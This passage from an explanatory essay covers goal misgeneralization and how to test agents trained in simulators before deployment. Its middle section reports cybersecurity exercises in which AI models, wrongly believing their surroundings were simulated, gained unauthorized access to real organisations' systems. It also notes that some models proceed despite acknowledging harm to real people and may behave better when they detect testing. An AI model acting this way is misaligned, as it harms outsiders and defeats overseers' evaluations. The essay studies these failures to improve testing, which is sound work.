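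The researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent had the information to do better, because its inputs included the negative rewards it had just received. But following the partner had never been a mistake in training, so the agent had never needed to use its rewards to decide whether to stop.

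This is a worry for anyone who trains an agent with skilled people. If the captains in the simulator are always competent, "do what the captain's movements suggest" and "keep the ship safe" lead to the same actions. At sea, the boat might then follow a confused captain towards a sandbank. Training with more good captains would not help. Shah and colleagues relay a suggestion from the agent's original developers to train with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns when to follow. With human partners, this would mean asking some of them to make mistakes on purpose, and the trainers would still have to guess which kinds of mistakes matter.

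Agents can also cause the change in conditions themselves. In another of the group's games, agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around and shields were valuable. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem. Simulator episodes are usually much shorter than a real watch at sea, so an agent may never have met a long quiet spell after a success.

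### Training on the situations that tell two aims apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed why ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong aim. Suppose each episode is scored from 0 to 1, and a share α of training episodes contains a situation where the intended aim and a substitute call for different actions. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses nothing in the other episodes, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops short of the best possible average, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that pursues the substitute.

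If a ferry passes the whistle-obeying boat in one training episode in a thousand, obeying the ferry lowers the boat's average score by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.005 of the best score may never correct this. If ferries then appear in half of the episodes at sea, and obeying them lowers the boat's score by more than 0.8 each time, its average score falls by more than 0.4.

The proposed remedy uses regret, the gap between the agent's expected score in a situation and the highest expected score any policy could achieve there. A second program searches for the situations with the most regret and adds them to training. A boat that obeys ferries has high regret whenever one passes, so the program would keep sending ferries until the boat learned to ignore them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε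 of the best possible score in deployment, however often each situation comes up there.

The proof assumes that the simulator can produce the relevant situations and that the reward is correct in them. In the group's experiments in small grid worlds, domain randomization produced goal misgeneralization. The regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they did not always find the policies the theory describes.

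So how often a situation comes up in training matters for an agent's aim as well as its score. But the theorem shows only that an agent can keep the wrong aim when situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare, and the CoinRun result shows that a small share of such situations can be enough to correct it.

### Whether bigger models and longer training help

An agent's earlier training affects which aim it ends up with. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second object. They tested 108 such agents on 276 pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never had to choose between. A single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in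 about 90 per cent of the other pairs.

The agents' preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. When the two target objects shared a feature, agents valued the second object's new feature less than they would have otherwise. Swapping the order of the stages could also change the result greatly. Trainers who start an agent in a simple simulator with software partners and bring in people later should not assume that the later stage will replace the aim the agent formed in the first.

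Predicting which feature an agent will learn to pursue is harder. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young's method predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, but they developed it on these small mazes.

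There is much less evidence on the effect of model size. Shah and colleagues note that larger models are often more robust, and call for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that scale will help. If an agent plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding, improving the first while the second is wrong makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

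A language model's general knowledge can distract it from its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent in grid worlds. The agent succeeded every time when a key opened a door on the way to the goal, but a key with no use still influenced its behaviour. The paper speculates that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may have learned this from text written by people, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to seek keys from its rewards.

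### Taking the real world for a simulation

Agents built on language models have also learned about drills, tests and simulators from their training text, and they can reason in writing about whether they are in one. They may therefore depart from their trainers' intentions in another way, by behaving differently when they conclude that they are in a simulation.

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic described the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fuller study in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth. An outside partner had built all the exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet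 access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

The change of mind rests mainly on the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from that run separately to fresh copies of the model, which labelled 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly concluded that the system was real in about 1 per cent of its steps. In 72 per cent it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address the question. So the model could recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so during the task.

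Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changes. At one decision point, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, and in 88 per cent when the signs that it was real were stronger, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, and the model still looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22 per cent of those replays. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came last, but only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier.

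The other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that they were a replica, and stopped when it later recognised a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Evidence that it had no permission made it much less likely to continue, while more evidence that the company was real made no difference. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It tried repeatedly to give up an impossible task, but the command for doing so did not work.

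### Failed carry-over, or carry-over that was too faithful

Carry-over failed in the sense that Anthropic's trainers wanted models that would solve an exercise without harming outsiders, and the models did not behave that way on the real internet. But many of the tasks such models train on are simulations with fake websites and companies, where a reckless step hurts nobody. With no outsiders to harm, "solve the task" and "solve the task without harming outsiders" require the same actions, just as "go right" and "go to the coin" did in CoinRun. A habit of assuming that everything is part of the exercise would have been accurate in those simulations but was disastrous on the real internet.

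Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true. Most of these episodes came from computer tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution impossible. Anthropic suggests that such training may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

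That makes "too faithful" the better description, at least for Mythos 5, but it is not proven. The behaviour became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, which is hard to explain if reward was steadily strengthening it, and Anthropic found no single root cause. It is also unclear whether this was goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, which requires the feedback in training to have been correct. If flawed tasks sometimes rewarded breaking the rules, the agent learned from incorrect feedback. Trainers would then have to fix those rewards, whereas they would address goal misgeneralization by adding situations that training left out.

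Adding situations seems to help. Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had tried early versions of these tasks before the release but dropped them, partly out of concern that they made the model lazy, and it now regards dropping them as a mistake.

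Later models did better in a simulated reconstruction of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 33 per cent for the newer and more capable Mythos 5.1. Since Mythos 5 also did much worse than several older models, capability alone explains little of the difference. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were fake, and this time they were right, so it is hard to say how they would behave in a real system. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they notice they are being tested.

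### How much of the blame belongs to the set-up

One could argue that the models are hardly to blame, because the people who ran the exercises gave them a false description of their surroundings, told them to attack something, and left an internet connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

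This defence works best for the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to stop and could not. It is weaker for Mythos 5, just as the officers' mistake does not fully explain the gunners' actions if they see people waving on the deck and decide they must be dummies. It does not fit Opus 4.7 well, because that model had correctly identified the company as real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which AISI deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations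 where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The group found similar results in models from other companies.

The defence is partly right. The agents in all of these tests were asked to carry out an attack and ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would do such things in an office. But organisations make mistakes when setting up their systems, and users need an agent to notice when its instructions do not match what it finds. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that the model's own failures also need study.

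Armed forces deliberately mix the real and the simulated. The X-62A, a real jet, has flown against simulated missiles, and navies run exercises with the same ships and consoles they use in operations. A language-model agent that helped command such a force would regularly receive some evidence that a situation was real and some that it was simulated. If it had learned that doubtful cases are usually exercises, mistaking a live operation for an exercise even once could do great harm.

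### Controllers that have no concept of a simulation

Goal misgeneralization is a risk even for networks that cannot reason in words, such as those that fly jets or move robot arms. The CoinRun agents could not reason in words either. They had no memory, saw only the pixels on the screen, and could not have represented the idea of a simulation, yet they kept their skill and pursued the wrong goal. Most of the experiments on goal misgeneralization use small games, however, and many were designed to produce it. Shah and colleagues point out that such examples are little evidence of how common the problem is.

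The findings about discounted evidence apply much less to a controller trained only in a simulator, which has had no reason to learn to tell the simulator from the real world. If it happens to react to some difference in its inputs, engineers could look for that by changing one input at a time, without having to work through a written argument for carrying on.

Such a controller does resemble Mythos 5 in having trained in a simulation that left out parts of the real world. The Have Remy agents had probably never been penalised for making a crew sick, just as Mythos 5's simulated websites had no real customers. Either kind of agent could do harm because of these omissions without holding a false belief. The two problems could occur together in a system where a language model commands simpler networks, since a controller that flies exactly as it did in training would do so even if the language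 model had mistaken a real operation for an exercise.

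## What tests before deployment can show

The whistle-only boat would pass a final test in the simulator where it trained. Testers could find its faults before it went to sea only if their tests included silent turns and passing ferries and recorded the boat's actions as well as its score.

### Comparing decisions as well as scores

To measure whether a decision pattern carries over, testers need pairs of runs, one simulated and one real, with the same start. They could go about it like this:

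1. List the situations that matter, such as a signalled turn, a silent turn and a ferry's whistle.
2. Write down the required response to each one in advance, with a time limit, for example "turn with the ship within ten seconds".
3. Run each situation in the simulator and at sea, matching positions, speeds and weather as closely as possible, and record the boat's actions.
4. Sort the actions into a few kinds, such as turning with the ship, slowing down and holding course.
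5. Count how often the boat acted the same way in both runs of a pair, and separately how often it gave the required response.

Testers need both counts, because the whistle-only boat would hold its course through silent turns in both worlds and so agree with itself perfectly.

Agreement between simulated runs and runs at sea can also look better than it is. Suppose the boat turns with the ship in 90 of 100 simulated runs and 90 of the 100 matching runs at sea, and slows down in the rest.

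| | Turns at sea | Slows at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the simulator | 82 | 8 |
| Slows in the simulator | 8 | 2 |

The boat gives the required response equally often in both worlds, and it acts the same way in 84 of the 100 pairs. A boat that slowed down at random in a tenth of its runs in each world would match in about 82 pairs, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A captain who had learned when the boat slows down in the simulator would therefore know almost nothing about when it slows down at sea.

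That disagreement might come from chance rather than a flaw in the simulator, since waves differ from run to run and some policies choose at random. To check, testers should also run each simulated start twice. If the two simulated runs agree in only 85 per cent of pairs, the boat is hard to predict, and 84 per cent agreement between simulator and sea is about as much as anyone could expect.

A high correlation between simulated and real scores can't replace this comparison. Suppose four versions of the boat score 50, 60, 70 and 80 in the simulator and 45, 55, 65 and 75 at sea. The correlation is 1, and the version that scores highest in the simulator also scores highest at sea. But the boat earns points only for distance, so every version could turn with the ship in the simulator and cross to its other side at sea, losing five points, and the correlation would still be 1. It would also be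 1 if the scores at sea were only 5, 6, 7 and 8.

### Second simulators and replays

Before paying for sea trials, testers can try the agent in a different simulator. He, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* with policies that control eight on-ramps of an expressway in Changchun, China. They trained the policies in a fast model of traffic flow, then froze the weights and tested them in a slower simulator that moves individual vehicles and includes lane changes and merging, with the same starting conditions and traffic demand.

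Averaged over five runs, a network that controlled the ramps directly let the most traffic through in the fast simulator used for training, but it lost 10.1 per cent in the detailed simulator and fell from first place to third of four. Another policy, in which a language model chose a strategy for each ramp and ordinary controllers carried it out, lost only 3.8 per cent and rose from second place to first. A buyer who relied on the ranking from the training simulator would have picked the wrong policy. However, the test compared only scores, and neither simulator contained real drivers.

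Once an agent has run in the real world, testers can rebuild that run in the simulator. Lockheed Martin says this method let its engineers develop, debug and test updates to the Have Remy agents within hours. To check that a simulator can predict an agent's behaviour and not only reproduce it, engineers can tune the simulator on half of the recorded runs and then use it to predict the agent's actions in the other half.

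A replay can also help locate the fault. Testers can place the simulated ship and boat exactly where they were at a given moment at sea, let the simulator produce the radar and microphone signals, and see which action the policy chooses. If a policy without memory or random choices acts differently than it did at sea, the simulated signals must differ from the real ones in a way that changes its action.

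### How many trials it takes

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. This limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 |
| 27 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
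| 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 |

HAVE HEAT reported 27 intercepts. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as one in ten. Have Remy's 100 or so test points could have lowered that upper limit to about 3 per cent, but only if none had failed. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one fails.

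The formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the real task. If testers repeat each of ten starting positions ten times, and the boat does much the same thing each time it starts from a given position, they learn little more than they would from ten trials. The limit is then closer to 26 per cent than to 3 per cent. Trials are representative if testers draw them from the same mix of captains, weather and traffic that the boat will meet in service.

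A simulator can run 30,000 encounters overnight, which would take 5,000 hours at sea at ten minutes each. But simulated runs alone can't show how often the boat will fail at sea. Testers also need matched pairs, in which the same encounter is run in the simulator and at sea. If the boat fails at sea, either it also fails in the simulator or the two outcomes differ, so the failure rate at sea is at most the simulated failure rate plus the share of pairs with different outcomes. Thirty thousand simulated runs without a failure show that the simulated failure rate is close to zero. But if the testers have only 100 matched pairs, then even if the outcomes match in all of them, the true share that differ could still be 3 per cent, and so could the failure rate at sea. To show that the rate is lower, they need more trials at sea or other good reasons to trust the simulator.

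### The mix of situations

An agent's average score also depends on how often each kind of situation comes up. Suppose an agent responds correctly in 99 per cent of ordinary situations and 60 per cent of rare ones. If rare situations make up 2 per cent of the trials, it scores 0.98 × 99 + 0.02 × 60 = 98.2 per cent. If they make up 20 per cent, the same agent scores 91.2 per cent and fails about five times as often.

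A hundred trials from the easier mix would include two rare situations on average, and about one such set in eight would include none. Testers would do better to set up rare situations on purpose, perhaps 50 of each kind, and report a separate success rate for each. A harbour master who knows the local traffic could then work out the expected success rate there, which is impossible from the average alone, however many trials went into it.

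### Tests written to find weaknesses

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a method from software engineering, where programmers write tests that pair awkward inputs with the correct outputs. Each test put an Overcooked agent in a situation where a person could easily tell what it should do, and gave the agent limited time to act. In one, the partner stands still and the agent should take over the partner's work. In another, the agent is blocking a partner who keeps trying to deliver soup, and should move out of the way.

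The group left out situations where the right response was debatable. It also varied the starting positions, because irrelevant details can change how a learned agent behaves.

No learned agent scored above 65 per cent. A hand-written planning program scored 86 per cent on the tests with unusual kitchens and 95 per cent on most of the tests with unusual partners, so high scores were possible. The program had almost no memory but scored 75 per cent on tests meant to require remembering what the partner had been doing, so some of those tests were probably measuring something else.

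When the researchers started training episodes from moments in games between people, the agents generally passed more tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. A buyer who looked only at average reward would have had no reason to prefer the more robust agents, and would sometimes have rejected them. Training with a variety of models of human players improved both measures when the models imitated recorded players, but not when they were hand-written planners.

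Knott and colleagues first tried to test agents' robustness with human partners, but people's play varied so much that the researchers would have needed huge samples to learn anything.

The robot tests in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also distinguish between policies that score similarly on standard tasks. One policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 97.8 per cent of ordinary attempts and another, π0.5, in 93.3 per cent. When conditions changed during the attempt, FastWAM fell to 70.1 per cent and π0.5 only to 73.8 per cent. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports that robots made almost the same movements after meaningless text had replaced the instruction, so success on the standard tasks had not shown that they were following instructions.

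Such tests lose some of their value once developers train on them. After training on a small number of extra demonstrations of the changed conditions, π0.5 improved its average success rate across five kinds of change from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent, on tasks left out of that training. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where its success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent. With a shifted camera, it still succeeded only 20.8 per cent of the time. The higher average is therefore little evidence of how the robot would handle a kind of change that nobody included.

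### Noticing the unfamiliar

Designers can add a detector that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike those from training, so that the agent can stop or call a person. Every detector misses some unfamiliar inputs and raises some false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90 per cent of these but also reacts to 1 per cent of the familiar ones. In 100,000 inputs, it would miss ten unfamiliar ones and give the captain 90 justified alarms and 999 false ones. With about eleven false alarms for every justified one, many captains would stop paying attention. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar inputs.

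Some dangerous inputs look familiar. A ferry's short blast may sound just like the ship's. When the ship turns silently, its radar track bends as it does after a whistle, and the boat hears silence most of the time anyway. Only the combination is new, so a detector that checks the radar and the microphone separately will miss it. Testers should therefore try the detector on situations its designers did not use to tune it, and count the misses that led to a wrong action.

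An alarm also needs a safe response. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a pause after conditions changed raised the success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points for four policies, but lowered it by 16 points for a fifth. The researchers had made the changes themselves, so they knew when a pause might help. A real detector would sometimes trigger the pause late or when nothing had changed. Stopping is also easier for a robot arm at a table than for a boat in front of a turning ship.

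### Widening use in stages

Operators can test the software in real service while limiting the harm a failure could do. At first the software might only record what it would have done while a person steers. This tests it on real weather and on other boats' captains, but those captains are reacting to the person's steering, so the test cannot show how they would respond to the software's. Next the software might steer in open water by day, with someone on board to take over, and later in harbours and at night.

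After 300 clean encounters in open water, the upper limit on the failure rate there is about 1 per cent. The count has to start again for harbours because the mix of situations is different. Operators also have to decide how to treat takeovers, in which the safety crew steps in. If they leave these encounters out, a bad boat with an alert crew will show no failures. It is safer to count a takeover as a failure unless a replay gives good reason to think the boat would have coped.

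Updating the boat's software causes the same problem as moving the boat to harbours. If developers replace the software every week and the boat has 300 encounters a week, no version has enough encounters to show a failure rate below that 1 per cent. Developers can reduce repeated testing by running the old and new versions through thousands of simulated situations and repeating real trials only where the two act differently. This comparison will miss any difference that appears only at sea.

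### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2025). It requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and "realistic" testing, both during development and under operational conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that systems must be "sufficiently robust", and that a system unable to complete an engagement as its commander intended must break it off or ask for more human input, which it can do only if it detects the problem.

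The directive also requires retesting after a change to the system's operating state, for example through machine learning, to confirm that the system still works as intended and has kept its safety features. A strict reading of this requirement would make it very hard to field a weapon that keeps learning in service. Updates within hours, as in Have Remy, suit an experiment with a safety pilot on board and simulated missiles, but would leave little time for realistic retesting of a fielded weapon.

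These rules may change. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* reports that a national security memorandum has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Realistic trials cost more than other tests, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

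European aviation rules for machine learning are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published guidance for systems that assist people and those that work in a team with them. Under its approach, developers have to define the operating conditions the learned component is meant for, called the operational design domain. This gives testers a stated range to sample from, as the third view in this dispute would recommend. Retraining a network in a certified aircraft would normally change the aircraft's design, which already requires approval under European rules.

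EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, which would turn the general approach into regulation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that another proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the separate branches of aviation.

### Situations nobody thought to test

Even with all these methods, tests may miss the situations that matter most because nobody thought to include them. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigations found that its software recognised pedestrians accurately in simulation but poorly handled people who behaved unexpectedly, such as those who crossed the road outside a crossing or walked beside a bicycle.

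Even testing every change separately would not show how well a policy handles changes that occur together. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on some changes separately and then together. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0 per cent of attempts with one change and 92.5 per cent with another. If the two had caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 65 per cent of attempts with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5 per cent. The test suite has 42 kinds of change, which make 861 possible pairs and 11,480 possible sets of three, too many to test on a real robot.

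The best reply is that random sampling can include situations testers have not imagined. If they draw 1,000 encounters at random from real service and the boat handles them all, its failure rate from all causes, including those nobody has thought of, is probably below 0.3 per cent. A fair sample of city driving would have contained many people crossing the road in the wrong place.

Random sampling is unlikely to reveal situations that are both rare and disastrous. If one encounter in 100,000 makes the boat ram its ship, 1,000 random trials have a 99% chance of missing it. Fifty boats with 100 encounters a day each would meet it about every 20 days. Deployment is then the real test, so operators need to limit the damage one boat can do beforehand and learn from near misses before the first collision. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and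 near misses for this purpose. Licensing examiners accept a similar risk with human pilots, but they have better grounds for doing so.

The reply is weaker when someone can cause these situations deliberately. An enemy who discovers the one encounter in 100,000 where the agent fails will try to arrange it every time, so the failure rate in ordinary service is a poor guide to the failure rate in battle. Testers can pay skilled opponents to look for such weaknesses, and should give them time to adapt to the agent, but the result depends on how good those opponents are. Language-model agents pose a related problem, because some can tell when they are being tested. If an agent behaves better in trials than in service, the trials are not representative, and running more of the same kind will not correct this.
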